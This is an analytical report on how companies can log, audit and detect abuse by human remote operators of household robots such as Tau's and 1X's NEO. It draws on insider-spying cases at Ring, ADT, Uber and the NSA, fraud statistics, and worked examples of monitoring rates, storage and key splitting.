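# Session recording, audit trails and anomaly detection for remote operators of household robots

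## Remote operators in the home and the abuse at issue

Some household robots rely on a remote *operator* for part of their work. The operator sees the room through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs over a network connection. This arrangement, called teleoperation, lets a company sell cleaning or laundry folding before its software can do either reliably. It also lets a stranger see inside a home for long periods.

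Recording what the operator sees and does is an obvious safeguard, but it is hard to say how much protection it gives. A company with many robots produces more video than its staff will watch, and some of those staff may be able to open the recordings or edit the logs. Direct evidence is scarce because the services are new, so much of the relevant evidence comes from home cameras, hospitals, call centres and police databases.

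### Why a person is still at the controls

Companies use autonomous robots commercially for navigation, such as food delivery, but not for most household tasks, according to *Where autonomy works*, Epoch AI's review of what robots can reliably do. *Tau Robotics*, a profile of a San Francisco start-up by Pebblebed, one of its investors, attributes this to clutter and a lack of data. A home robot must cope with whatever lies on the floor, while a factory arm stays bolted down in an orderly space. There is also no store of recorded housework comparable to the web text that language models learned from.

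Operators also help relieve the shortage of data, because a model may learn from their movements to do the chore alone. A company would therefore want to record its operators even if none of them ever misbehaved.

How much the remote operator does is unclear even within a single company. Alexander Koch, Tau's co-founder and chief executive, says in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that mostly humans direct it. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a magazine reporter's test, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl says it can already vacuum and mop without human help. They may be describing different tasks, since pushing a vacuum cleaner is easier than deciding where it should go. Either way, a remote operator watches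 every visit, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

The Gadgeteer reports that Gatsby, another San Francisco service, said it completed a fully autonomous clean in May 2026. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes a Gatsby robot working alone in an apartment for about three hours, but this does not rule out a person watching remotely.

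Koch expects to phase operators out around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told CBS News that effective home service is another decade off. An opinion piece in The Robot Report favors keeping operators permanently, and urges the company 1X to offer its home robot as a way for remote workers to clean homes, hotels and eldercare facilities.

### NEO and Tau in late 2026

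That robot is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid about five and a half feet tall, which costs $20,000 outright or $499 a month. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production and that it planned to ship the first customer orders in 2026. In an October review, Mchunu (2026) still described NEO as available for pre-order. Delivery to a paying household remains unconfirmed, so the controls described below are promises about a product that customers may not yet have.

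Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that when NEO cannot do a chore, the owner schedules a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode and lists the tasks. A 1X employee then puts on a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes a day the Wall Street Journal spent with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, when a person in a headset controlled the robot for every task. NEO also has four microphones, so a session could transmit sound as well as pictures.

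1X lets owners block any takeover they have not approved and have people blurred in the operator's view, The Jerusalem Post reports. Owners can also set time windows for operators and mark no-go zones, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, which the robot may not enter under remote control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. These controls limit what an operator can access, but not what the operator does with what remains visible. With people blurred, an operator can still read mail left on a table.

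Tau Robotics, which sells visits instead of robots, began sending humanoids into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. Koch counted only eight robots, most of them in use for development, in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Newsroom America reports that the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reported that in December the service was still open only to selected applicants and that Tau usually sent two robots to a home, with a person operating each from a central location.

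A Tau operator wears goggles and sees live video from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists. The company says it has disabled the microphones. The operator can talk to the customer through a speaker but cannot hear a reply. To make beds and fold laundry, the operator performs the motions, and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. An adult must stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can stop it.

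With Tau, bedrooms and bathrooms are off-limits unless the customer opts in, and customers can exclude other rooms or objects. According to Tau, as quoted by KTVU, the operator receives these instructions before the visit and keeps the robot out. The restriction is meant to restrain the operator, but it works only if the operator obeys it. 1X describes NEO's no-go zones as a limit on the robot itself during remote control, which would be a stronger safeguard if it works as described. The services also treat faces differently. Tau leaves them unblurred in its footage but promises not to run facial recognition on them.

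Both companies appear to keep remote operation in-house. NEO's operators are 1X employees, and CBS News refers to Tau's as the company's own technicians. Tau says its live feed goes only to an operator station inside its facility, but The Gadgeteer notes that staff can open saved video from elsewhere.

### What counts as abuse

In this report, operator abuse means using authorised access to watch, record, look up information or act in a home for private purposes. Examples include continuing to watch a customer who is undressing, copying down a bank balance, searching old footage for an acquaintance's address, and using the robot's hand to open a drawer out of curiosity.

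People other than operators could also commit some of this abuse. An *insider* is anyone, including a contractor, whose job gives them permitted access to the robots, their video or the logs. At Tau, insiders also include supervisors, support staff, engineers and the firms that store and process data. A labelling vendor has view-only access, so its workers can still look at files even if they can't download them.

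The definition excludes outside hackers, because they have no authorized access to misuse. It also excludes accidents and anything the company does openly under terms the customer accepted, however unwelcome. For example, it excludes Tau's training of its models on unblurred video of people's homes, which is a debatable company policy rather than an operator's private act.

Abuse leaves different traces depending on whether anybody approved the connection. A *session* is one continuous period in which an operator is connected to one robot. The *event log* is the time-stamped list of who connected to which robot, when, for what stated reason and with what permissions. Suppose an operator connects to a customer's NEO at 11:40 p.m. with no booking. The event log then contains a session with no match in the list of owner approvals, so comparing the two lists exposes it without anyone having to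 watch video. The comparison misses connections that an engineer makes through a maintenance tool that doesn't write to the log.

Misuse inside an approved session is harder to detect because the booking, operator and times are all correct, so the event log looks the same as it would after honest work. Any trace would be in the *session recording*, the stored video, sound and control commands of the session. It might show the head camera resting on a letter for forty seconds, or the robot entering an off-limits room. Even this evidence may be ambiguous, since an operator who looks under the bed could be searching for a dropped sock. Some abuse leaves no trace, such as when an operator photographs the display with a phone or remembers where the spare key hangs. Similar abuse has occurred at the home-security companies Ring and ADT, where insiders watched customers through cameras that their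 jobs let them access.

### Four uses of a log

The *audit trail* consists of the event log, the session recordings, and the record of who has opened them. It can serve at least four purposes, and a company may achieve one while failing at the rest, though people tend to speak of the trail as one safeguard.

Recording a session can deter abuse even if nobody ever opens the recording, as long as operators think that somebody might open it and that they would lose their jobs if it showed abuse.

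Detecting abuse requires a person or program to review the audit trail without waiting for a complaint. Recording sessions is not enough, even if operators believe they are being watched.

Once a session is under suspicion, proving what happened depends more on storage than on staffing. The recording must still exist, and whoever judges the case must have grounds to think that nobody has changed it. A *tamper-evident log* provides those grounds because it lets a checker detect later changes or deletions, although it cannot prevent them.

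An audit trail can also clear an innocent operator. During the magazine reporter's first Tau visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A nervous customer might suspect that someone was using the motionless robot's cameras to spy on them. Weinzierl attributed the stalls to heat that shut off the operator's equipment. A complete log would show the connection dropping at those moments, so the operator would not have to rely on their own account alone.

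These purposes can conflict with the customer's privacy. Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and keeps written service records (what the robot cleaned, how long it took, what went wrong) for seven years. A customer may have excellent reasons to ask for deletion the day after a visit, but this may remove the best evidence of what the operator did. It may also remove the operator's best defence if the customer accuses them a month later. Tau says it records no audio when the microphones are off, so the customer's memory may be the only record of what an operator said through the speaker.

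### An invented fleet, and the words for measuring it

Neither service is large enough, or discloses enough, to supply figures for a calculation, so this report uses an invented company, the *example fleet*. Its 200 operators each run 12 half-hour sessions a day, which makes 2,400 sessions and 1,200 hours of video daily. For comparison, Koch told CBS News that Tau plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. With two robots working for an hour per cleaning, that would be 2,000 hours a week, roughly a quarter of the example fleet's 8,400.

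Watching every session at normal speed would take 150 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, nearly one for every operator. A company is more likely to run a *sampling audit*, in which people review a chosen fraction of sessions, or to have software scan all sessions and flag suspicious ones for review. The time between a session and its review is the *review delay*. Customers can also do some checking if the company gives them an *access history*, a list of the sessions and data accesses for their own robot.

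Three rates describe how well the checking works. On a hypothetical day, 4 of the 2,400 sessions are abusive, and a monitor that scans every session flags 3 of those 4 and 24 innocent ones.

- The *hit rate* is the share of abusive sessions that the monitor recognises among those it examines: 3 of 4, or 75 per cent.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent sessions that it flags: 24 of 2,396, or 1 per cent.
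- *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that turn out to be abusive: 3 of 27, or 11 per cent.

Even if a monitor wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest sessions, eight out of nine of its alarms can still be false, because honest sessions are so much more common than abusive ones.

### What is public about real operators

Tau is fairly open about what it records. The Gadgeteer reports that it logs video, depth and spatial data, telemetry (readings from the robot's own sensors) and every motion input the operator sends, which is most of what an investigator would want. Much less is public about who looks at these records. KTVU reports that supervisors and support staff get access to footage when a customer complains or an operating or safety issue arises. Neither outlet mentions routine review of sessions without a complaint. NEO's owner controls don't show whether anyone at 1X checks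 a session after it ends.

Neither outlet reports a Tau operator abusing a session, nor does CBS News. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* describes a related episode in which iRobot, which makes the Roomba, collected video in product testers' homes and sent it to contractors outside the United States for labelling. The company claimed that its tester agreement covered this, but some testers felt they had not agreed to it. Nobody was steering the vacuums, so this was not operator abuse, but it showed footage of private homes to insiders whom the testers had not expected.

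The lack of a reported case at Tau is weak evidence of good conduct. Even if someone had examined 200 visits with perfect accuracy and found no abuse, the result could not comfortably exclude an abuse rate of 1.5 per cent, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no abusive visits. In the example fleet, that rate would mean 36 abusive sessions a day.

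## How insider spying through cameras and databases was discovered

Tau's clean record is less reassuring because four well-documented cases suggest that organisations often discover spying by their own staff late, and partly by luck. Ring and ADT supplied cameras for customers' homes, so they are the closest precedents for a household robot. Uber kept records of where its passengers travelled, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) held intercepted phone calls and emails. In all four cases, staff could misuse the data through access that came with their jobs.

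### A colleague's report and a customer's phone call

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Ring over its handling of customers' video. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the FTC alleged that until September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's recordings, whether or not their work required it. It also alleged that until July 2017 nothing stopped them from downloading and keeping the recordings. Ring settled the case without admitting the allegations.

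Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them his colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often watched for an hour or more a day. A co-worker noticed this, which no technical measure had detected, and told her supervisor, who said it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that the man was watching nothing but "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

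The supervisor's first answer was wrong but plausible. An engineer with such broad access might well open dozens of accounts in a week, so the number alone was weak evidence of spying. The employee's choice of accounts revealed the spying, and a record of the videos he had opened would have shown that choice. Ring probably had at least a partial record, since it could review some of his activity afterwards, but the FTC alleged that Ring did not monitor staff access to video before January 2018.

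Ring restricted employees' access to customer video in stages, but abuse continued. In January 2018, an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. In August 2020, a whistleblower told Ring about a former employee who had given its devices to a number of people and watched their video without their knowledge between March 2018 and September 2019. He had left the company almost a year before the report, allegedly taking copies of the videos. The FTC said Ring learned of all these incidents from employees' reports, which the company had neither trained nor asked them to make.

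ADT took far longer to notice. During service visits, one of its technicians in the Dallas area added his own email address to customers' accounts. ADT said he had misused a service mode in Pulse, the system customers use to operate their alarms and cameras. The software then treated him as a verified user, so he could watch the live video from anywhere. He admitted opening roughly 200 accounts more than 9,600 times in four and a half years, an average of nearly six times a day, according to *ADT Technician Pleads Guilty to Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021) from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas. He chose homes where attractive women lived. A judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison, according to the same office's *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021).

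ADT (2020) put the number of affected customers at 220 and said it learned of the intrusion when a customer called about an unauthorised email address on their account. Customers who sued the company claimed the discovery came "by luck and happenstance", according to BuzzFeed News, because the caller was reporting a technical problem and revealed the intruder inadvertently. ADT could have found the intrusion in its own records, since the same address appeared on some 220 unrelated accounts. A search for any address attached to more than a handful of households would presumably have found it years earlier, without anyone having to watch a video.

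Once ADT knew what to look for, it could use its records to identify the other affected accounts and tell families roughly how often he had looked. The figures differ. In one lawsuit, *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2020), a woman who had been a teenager at the time said that ADT told her mother of nearly one hundred accesses. BuzzFeed News later found a claim of at least 73 for what appears to be the same home. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the lawsuits alleged seven years of spying, longer than the period in the guilty plea.

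The technician's method would also defeat a comparison of a household robot's event log with the owner's approvals. An installer who added himself to the owner's app as a family member could approve his own sessions, and each would have a matching booking. To catch him, the company would also have to log every change to the list of people who can give approval, and someone would have to check those changes. ADT has since begun emailing Pulse customers whenever a new user joins their account, and it sends them a quarterly list of authorised users. It also said it was introducing automated detection of abnormal account activity.

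### Uber's lapsed monitoring

Uber publicly promised to monitor staff access to user data but did not keep doing so. In November 2014 journalists reported on "God View", an internal tool that displayed riders' personal information, and on an executive's suggestion that the company look into the private lives of journalists who criticized it. Uber replied that data security specialists were closely and continually monitoring and auditing access to accounts.

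According to the FTC's 2018 complaint *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but neither designed nor staffed it for continuous review of access by its thousands of employees and temporary workers. Around August 2015, Uber stopped using the system and began to develop another. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up promptly on automated alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as its own executives, and checked access to other accounts only when an employee reported a co-worker.

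The company may have had a good reason to drop the first system, since a monitor that raises too many false alarms wastes reviewers' time. Running without adequate monitoring until the replacement was ready, while the website still promised continuous auditing, is harder to defend. Protecting the executives first is even harder to defend. It would be similar for a robot company to review sessions only in its own managers' homes.

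The FTC did not say how many riders' records employees misused in those months, or how many of the neglected alerts were correct. The case is good evidence that monitoring can lapse, but it doesn't show how much abuse the monitoring would have caught.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

In September 2013 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) sent Senator Charles Grassley a letter listing 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003. NSA employees, staff of other agencies and military personnel had searched intercepted communications without a valid reason, or had ordered the system to start collecting from a phone number, often a partner's. The letter is useful because it covers both the NSA's successful audits and its failures, with enough detail to sort most of the cases by how they were discovered.

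| How the misuse came to light | Case numbers | Time from first misuse to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph test | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Seven years in case 1, about two in case 2, the same calendar year in cases 3 and 7, unknown in case 6 |
| Audit | 8, 10, 11, 12 | Four days in case 8, the same calendar year in the others |
| Compliance office | 9 | Less than two years |
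| Tip | 4 | About five years |
| Unexplained | 5 | Unknown |

The quickest discovery involved a member of the military who, on his first day with access, searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit at his site found the searches four days later. He said he had wanted to practise on the system. The slowest involved a civilian who looked up his girlfriend's phone records "out of curiosity" in 2004 and reported it only in 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. Another case was discovered through a tip from a woman who suspected that a man she was involved with was listening to her calls. Since about 1998, he had targeted nine phone numbers belonging to women.

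The audits show that checking logs can uncover abuse very quickly when somebody does it, but not that audits generally find abuse within days. If an audit misses a case, that case can only enter the list later and by another route, so the long delays collect among the tips and confessions. Some misuse stayed hidden until the person confessed. Few robot companies could put their operators through polygraph tests, and without those tests some of those five cases would probably never have surfaced.

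The five cases that auditors or the compliance office caught all involved searches of communications that the agency already held. No audit was credited with catching any of the four cases in which staff clearly ordered new collection on a phone number. All five also date from 2005 or later, while most of the others began earlier. Auditors may have checked searches more closely than collection orders, or auditing may have improved over time, but twelve cases are too few to tell which. A robot company could create a similar gap by auditing who opens saved footage while leaving live sessions unchecked.

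### How employers find fraud

Investigators have counted workplace fraud far more thoroughly than workplace spying. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases they investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, internal audits 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. No other route, including automated monitoring of transactions and data, accounted for more than 5 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips and customers 21 per cent.

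The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds revealed by a tip also lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those that automated monitoring caught and 24 months for those that the police reported to the employer. Monitoring may have shortened the frauds it caught, but it may also catch the kinds of fraud that are easier to spot early.

Audits played a larger part in exposing older frauds in American banking and finance. Of 80 frauds, 67 were committed by insiders. Among the cases where the means of discovery is known, audits exposed 41 per cent, customer complaints, suspicious co-workers and other non-technical means exposed 39 per cent, and fraud-monitoring software exposed only 6 per cent. These percentages are based on about 44 cases, because the means of discovery is unknown for nearly half of the 80.

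In finance, too, logs were often most useful after somebody had raised the alarm. In one of the cases, customers reported that thieves had used their accounts, and investigators then used access logs to trace the leak to a branch manager. Audit logs helped identify the culprit in 74 per cent of an earlier set of 23 insider incidents at financial firms. A complaint does not always prompt an investigation, though. One bank looked for the thief, a temporary employee, only after a twelfth customer had complained about a missing deposit. Ring's supervisor was also slow to act, and ACFE found that people who report fraud outside a formal channel go most often to their direct supervisor.

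Tips would probably work less well against a robot operator than against an embezzler. Embezzlement leaves money missing, which a customer or bookkeeper may eventually notice, but a person watched through a robot has no such loss to discover. ADT's technician left his email address where a customer could read it. An operator who keeps the camera on a bedroom longer than necessary during an approved session doesn't have to leave anything for the customer to find.

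Colleagues may also be less able to notice spying by robot operators. A colleague can glance over an employee's shoulder and see the video on his monitor. Tau's and NEO's operators wear headsets, so a person at the next station cannot see what they are looking at unless the company also shows the picture on a screen. The high share of frauds detected through tips is therefore a poor reason for a robot company to wait for tips.

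### The abuse missing from the counts

All these figures cover only abuse that somebody discovered. They give the share of discoveries that came through each route, but not the share of all abuse that each route catches, which can be very different.

Suppose operators in the example fleet commit abuse in 300 sessions in a year. In 60 of them the operator connects without a booking, and in the other 240 he misuses a session the customer approved. Comparing the event log with the bookings exposes 54 of the unbooked connections, and colleagues happen to notice 12 of the abuses inside approved sessions. The company can truthfully report that its log check found 82 per cent of the 66 known cases, even though it missed 234 of the 300.

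If the company stopped comparing its log with its bookings and nothing else changed, it would know of only 12 cases, all reported by colleagues. Colleagues would then seem to be the best safeguard, although they would be noticing no more than before. Ring's known cases have this problem. Employees brought all of them to light, but the FTC's account gives little sign that anyone was checking by other means. The FTC said that Ring "has no idea" how much improper access there was before February 2019, and thought it highly likely that many more incidents had gone unnoticed.

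The median detection delay of 12 months also leaves out frauds that are still running and those that ended without discovery. Recent years look cleaner than they were because some cases have yet to be discovered. For example, the NSA employee who looked up his girlfriend in 2004 would not have appeared on any list the inspector general compiled before 2011.

Each source also includes only a selected set of cases. The NSA's letter covers only intentional misuse that investigators could substantiate. Most of the financial cases had ended in prosecution, and employers often prefer to keep such matters quiet. ACFE relies on cases that examiners choose to submit, and it acknowledges that its data do not represent all fraud.

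This filtering can also make monitoring software look less effective than it is. A monitor that blocks an improper search, or catches an employee on the first day, may leave nothing serious enough to prosecute. In one of the NSA cases, the system blocked a man's search for his own home number because it belonged to an American. The inspector general's list includes that refusal only because he had also searched for his girlfriend's number, which the system allowed.

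To get a better estimate, a company would have to start with sessions instead of known offenders. By thoroughly reviewing a random sample, it could estimate how common visible abuse was even when nobody had complained.

### No log, an unread log and an unanswered alert

When spying goes on for a long time, the company may have no log of it, a log that nobody reads, or an alert that nobody answers. The company needs to find out which of these happened, because each has a different remedy. Customers cannot tell, because they hear nothing in any of the three cases.

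Without a log, a company can't later reconstruct what happened. A former Ring employee allegedly left with other people's videos, and the FTC gave no details on whether Ring had recorded what he copied. If it hadn't, Ring could not establish from its own systems which videos he had. Adding logging, software or reviewers afterward would not recover that information.

ADT had a log, or at least account records, that nobody had checked for insider abuse. This kind of failure is easy to fix, and a single search can expose years of past abuse if the company still has the records. If ADT had deleted its login history after 90 days, it could still have found the technician's email address on the affected accounts, but it could not have counted how often he had logged in.

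Uber's system was already producing alerts, but the company lacked people to deal with them. The monitor described earlier flags 27 sessions a day in the example fleet, 3 of them abusive. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, the work takes nine hours a day, seven days a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If the robot company neglects the flags for nine months, as Uber did, about 7,300 will pile up, some 800 of them involving actual abuse. Clearing them would take one reviewer about 300 working days, during which the abusive operators could still be connecting to people's homes.

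## What a session record contains

Suppose a customer of the example fleet books half an hour of laundry folding in her living room for 2 p.m. She sets the operator's view to blur people and bars the robot from her bedroom. A thorough company would store roughly the following.

| Time | What the company stores | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 a.m. | The request: fold laundry, living room, half an hour | Did any job call for a connection? |
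| 9:12 a.m. | The approval, the account and phone that gave it, and the privacy settings in force | Did the customer agree, and to what? |
| 1:57 p.m. | The operator's sign-in, including failed attempts, with the workstation and headset | Who was at the controls? |
| 2:00 p.m. | The connection, from the company's server and from the robot | Did anyone connect outside the booking? |
| 2:00 to 2:27 p.m. | The video as the operator saw it, after blurring | What could the operator see? |
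| 2:00 to 2:27 p.m. | The video as the camera took it, before blurring | What was behind the blur? |
| 2:00 to 2:27 p.m. | The operator's commands, with the robot's location and joint positions | What did the operator make the robot do? |
| 2:11 and 2:13 p.m. | Each change to the blur or the closed rooms, with the account that made it | Did somebody weaken the customer's protection? |
| 2:27 p.m. | The disconnection, its cause and the amount of video sent | Did the pictures stop when the job did? |

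The company should also store when each account joined the household, which would help to expose an intruder like ADT's technician.

It helps to log the connection at both ends, because the robot can record a sign-in made through a maintenance tool that bypasses the company's log. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) advises people who test robots to check that the machine logs both successful and failed logins, and to look through its logs for power cycles and for parts that somebody connected or removed. If a login appears in the robot's log but not in the company's, somebody should have to explain it.

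Each change to the settings needs its own entry. If the company stored only the settings at the start and end of this session, it would see that the blur was on both times and miss the two minutes when it was off. The entry should also record who made the change. The customer may have turned the blur off so that the robot could safely hand her a towel, but a support engineer would find turning it off harder to justify.

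Suppose the robot rolls into the bedroom at 2:20. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) discusses a similar problem with a drone that enters restricted airspace. The pilot may have steered it there, an attacker may have taken over, or the drone may have miscalculated its position. To tell which explanation fits the robot, an investigator needs the operator's commands, the robot's estimate of its position, and the map of closed rooms as it stood at 2:20. If the robot placed itself in the hallway while the operator pushed forward, the navigation was probably at fault, even though the commands alone would make the operator look guilty.

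The end of a session can be hard to determine because the control link and the video feed may be separate. If the robot records how many minutes of video it sends, the company can compare that total with the length of the stored recording. If the robot sent 31 minutes and the company stored 27, somebody might have watched four minutes that were not recorded. Kacianka and colleagues say that any log used to assign responsibility should be complete in this way, that its entries should be true and impossible to alter, and that logging should not slow the machine down.

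For most questions about spying, the blurred video is better evidence than the unblurred one because it shows what the operator could see, including anyone the blur failed to hide. The unblurred video also shows things the operator never saw. It is useful mainly after a physical incident, such as the robot's arm touching somebody hidden by the blur, or when the suspect is an engineer with access to the raw feed. If the robot did the blurring itself, the company would not need to receive the raw video at all, and investigations of operators would lose little evidence.

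### How much detail to keep

*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes a home study with a sparse recording. For seven days in September 2016, Henry Evans, a man with severe quadriplegia, had a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in his home. He controlled it with a head tracker and a single mouse button in 16 sessions totaling 22.5 hours. The robot logged every command he sent and recorded its joint positions four times a second, but stored only one camera image every four seconds. That makes about 20,000 images for the week, compared with 2.4 million for ordinary video at 30 frames a second.

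The study examined what a disabled person could do with a robot in his own home, so the researchers had no reason to design the log to detect spying. If a company used the same settings to record strangers operating its robots, a one-second look at a letter would have a one-in-four chance of appearing in a stored image. With eight such looks at unrelated moments, the chance of at least one appearing would be 90 per cent. The image might still be useless, because images were stored at half the width and height the camera could provide, which may make small print illegible.

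The joint positions would fill some of the gap. They include the angle of the robot's head, so an investigator could see that it turned towards the desk and stayed there for three seconds, but couldn't tell what was on the desk without an image from those seconds. The log also left out mouse movements and clicks that sent no command, so it would not show an operator hovering over something on the screen. The images came from the robot's camera, but Evans's screen also had graphics drawn over the picture, including a simulated three-dimensional view of the space around the gripper, so a company that wants to know what its operator saw has to record the display.

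Commands are hard to interpret on their own. When Grice and Kemp broke a feeding task down into steps, the robot's log gave them the individual movements, but they also used film, their own notes and interviews with Evans to establish which movements were scooping yogurt. Kacianka and colleagues make the same point with a cleaning robot that is alone in a room with a vase. Somebody later finds the vase broken. The robot logged a bump, but it often bumps into walls. If wall bumps usually come 30 seconds apart, or 5 when the robot is turning, a bump after 15 seconds is suspicious. Even then, the robot may only have startled a cat that knocked over the vase. With a human operator, the gripper commands for opening a drawer are the same whether the operator is putting away a towel or looking at what is inside.

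So a company investigating abuse needs continuous video, and the storage is affordable. At 3 megabits a second, video takes 1.35 GB an hour. The example fleet's 1,200 hours a day take 1.62 TB, or about 146 TB over 90 days. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, which is a realistic assumption, the archive costs about $2,900 a month, or $15 per operator. Tau's operators see three cameras at once. Storing all three streams, each both blurred and unblurred, would multiply the total by six, to about 875 TB and $17,500 a month, which is still small compared with the wages of 200 people.

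Storing one 100-kilobyte image every four seconds would take a fifteenth of the space of a single video stream. This would save about $2,700 a month, which isn't enough to justify losing most of the brief glances. The event log takes only 5 kilobytes per session. A year of logs would fit on a phone, so a company doesn't need to delete them early to save space.

### Tying a session to a person

A sign-in identifies an account, but the person wearing the headset may be a colleague who borrowed the password or took over the headset partway through a shift. A hardware security key makes borrowing an account harder, because the operator would have to hand over the key as well. To guard against mid-shift swaps, the company can have the software lock whenever the wearer takes the headset off and require a new sign-in. Some headsets, such as Apple's Vision Pro, can also check the wearer's iris. An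 investigator can check the sign-in against independent records, namely the shift roster and the building's door records.

An operator's movements may also identify them. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of more than 55,000 players of the rhythm game Beat Saber. The model identified the right player among all of them 94 per cent of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73 per cent of the time from 10 seconds. Later work suggests that this identifying information is hard to remove. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024), Nair, Miller and colleagues found that identification remained nearly perfect when they added noise to such data or reduced its frame rate, precision or number of dimensions.

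A robot company would have a much easier pool to search, with 200 operators instead of 55,000, and it may already have the data. Tau logs every motion input its operators send. But Beat Saber players all make similar fast swings at blocks, while an operator may fold shirts one day and vacuum the next. The software that converts arm movements into robot commands may also remove some of the differences between operators. Neither experiment tested people steering robots, so the accuracy figures don't apply directly to them.

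Even an accurate check would produce false alarms. If it wrongly rejected one legitimate session in 200, the example fleet would get 12 false mismatches a day, some of them because an operator had a sore shoulder or a new headset. A mismatch would justify asking the operator to sign in again, and perhaps checking the door records, but it would be weak evidence for dismissing someone. The company should also tell employees that it keeps a biometric profile of each of them, and that the profile could identify them in other virtual-reality software.

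### What the company's systems cannot record

A session recording looks normal even when the operator photographs the screen with a personal phone. This is harder with a headset, because the phone has to be aimed through a lens, but many workstations also show the same picture on a monitor, which is easy to photograph.

The company can ban phones from the room and enforce the ban with a camera. It can also embed a faint pattern in the picture, different for each session. If a photograph later appears online, the pattern may identify the session it came from, provided it survives the phone's camera and any cropping. This helps only when somebody publishes the photograph and somebody else recognises it.

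The recording also doesn't show what the operator paid attention to. If a letter at the edge of the picture is legible, he can read it without turning the robot's head, and the recording shows only that he could have. Eye tracking, which some headsets have, would give better evidence, but people's eyes move constantly and land on all sorts of things, so two seconds on an envelope wouldn't prove much about intent.

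### The recording as a second copy of the home

A session recording preserves what the customer is worried about someone seeing. An operator in the example fleet sees six hours of live video from other people's homes a day. A 90-day archive contains 108,000 hours, and anyone who can open it can pause, rewind and search. The Ring employee who watched at least 81 women was using stored recordings. A robot company that records its operators but leaves the archive open to its engineers may well make customers less safe than if it had recorded nothing.

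Shorter retention reduces this risk. Keeping video for 30 days instead of 90 cuts the archive to 36,000 hours, but a customer who complains in the sixth week will find no video, and an operator who knows the schedule can hope that nobody complains before the video is deleted. At ADT, the spying went on for over four years, longer than any tolerable retention period for video. It therefore makes sense to keep the event log for years and the video for weeks, with an exception for sessions under investigation. EU data-protection law supports this approach, since it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

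Encryption protects the archive against a stolen disk or a curious employee of the storage firm, but not against a supervisor whose account can decrypt everything. The company can improve on this by giving each session its own key. It can then delete a recording by destroying that key, which makes every backup copy unreadable at the same time.

The company can also split the key so that no single person can use it. *How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) describes a method in which software picks a random straight line whose height at zero is the key, then gives three people one point each. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can reach every possible height at zero. (The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes this exact.) The three people might be a security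 manager, a privacy officer and someone at an outside firm. A different split could give the customer a share that the company needs to recover the key, but a customer who lost that share would also lose the evidence.

Splitting the key also slows down honest reviewers, so it suits unblurred video better than the blurred version reviewers need every day. It doesn't protect the live feed or stop two key holders from colluding. The bigger gap is probably the training data. Tau trains its models on unblurred footage, and a sealed audit copy gives little protection if engineers can open the same footage in a training folder. The company would have to apply the same access rules to both.

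Each time someone opens a recording, a separate log should store who it was, which minutes they watched, whether they saw the blurred or unblurred version, whether they exported anything, and which case they opened it for. A program can do much of the work of checking these entries by listing every opening that has no matching case. It would miss a reviewer who invents cases, so someone outside the review team should occasionally read the reasons reviewers give. Customers may also have a legal right to see some of these entries.

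### Robot event recorders and legal duties to log

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argues that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that an accident investigator could work out why the robot acted as it did. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including accident investigators. A buyer can use these levels to specify how much information a machine must make available to each group.

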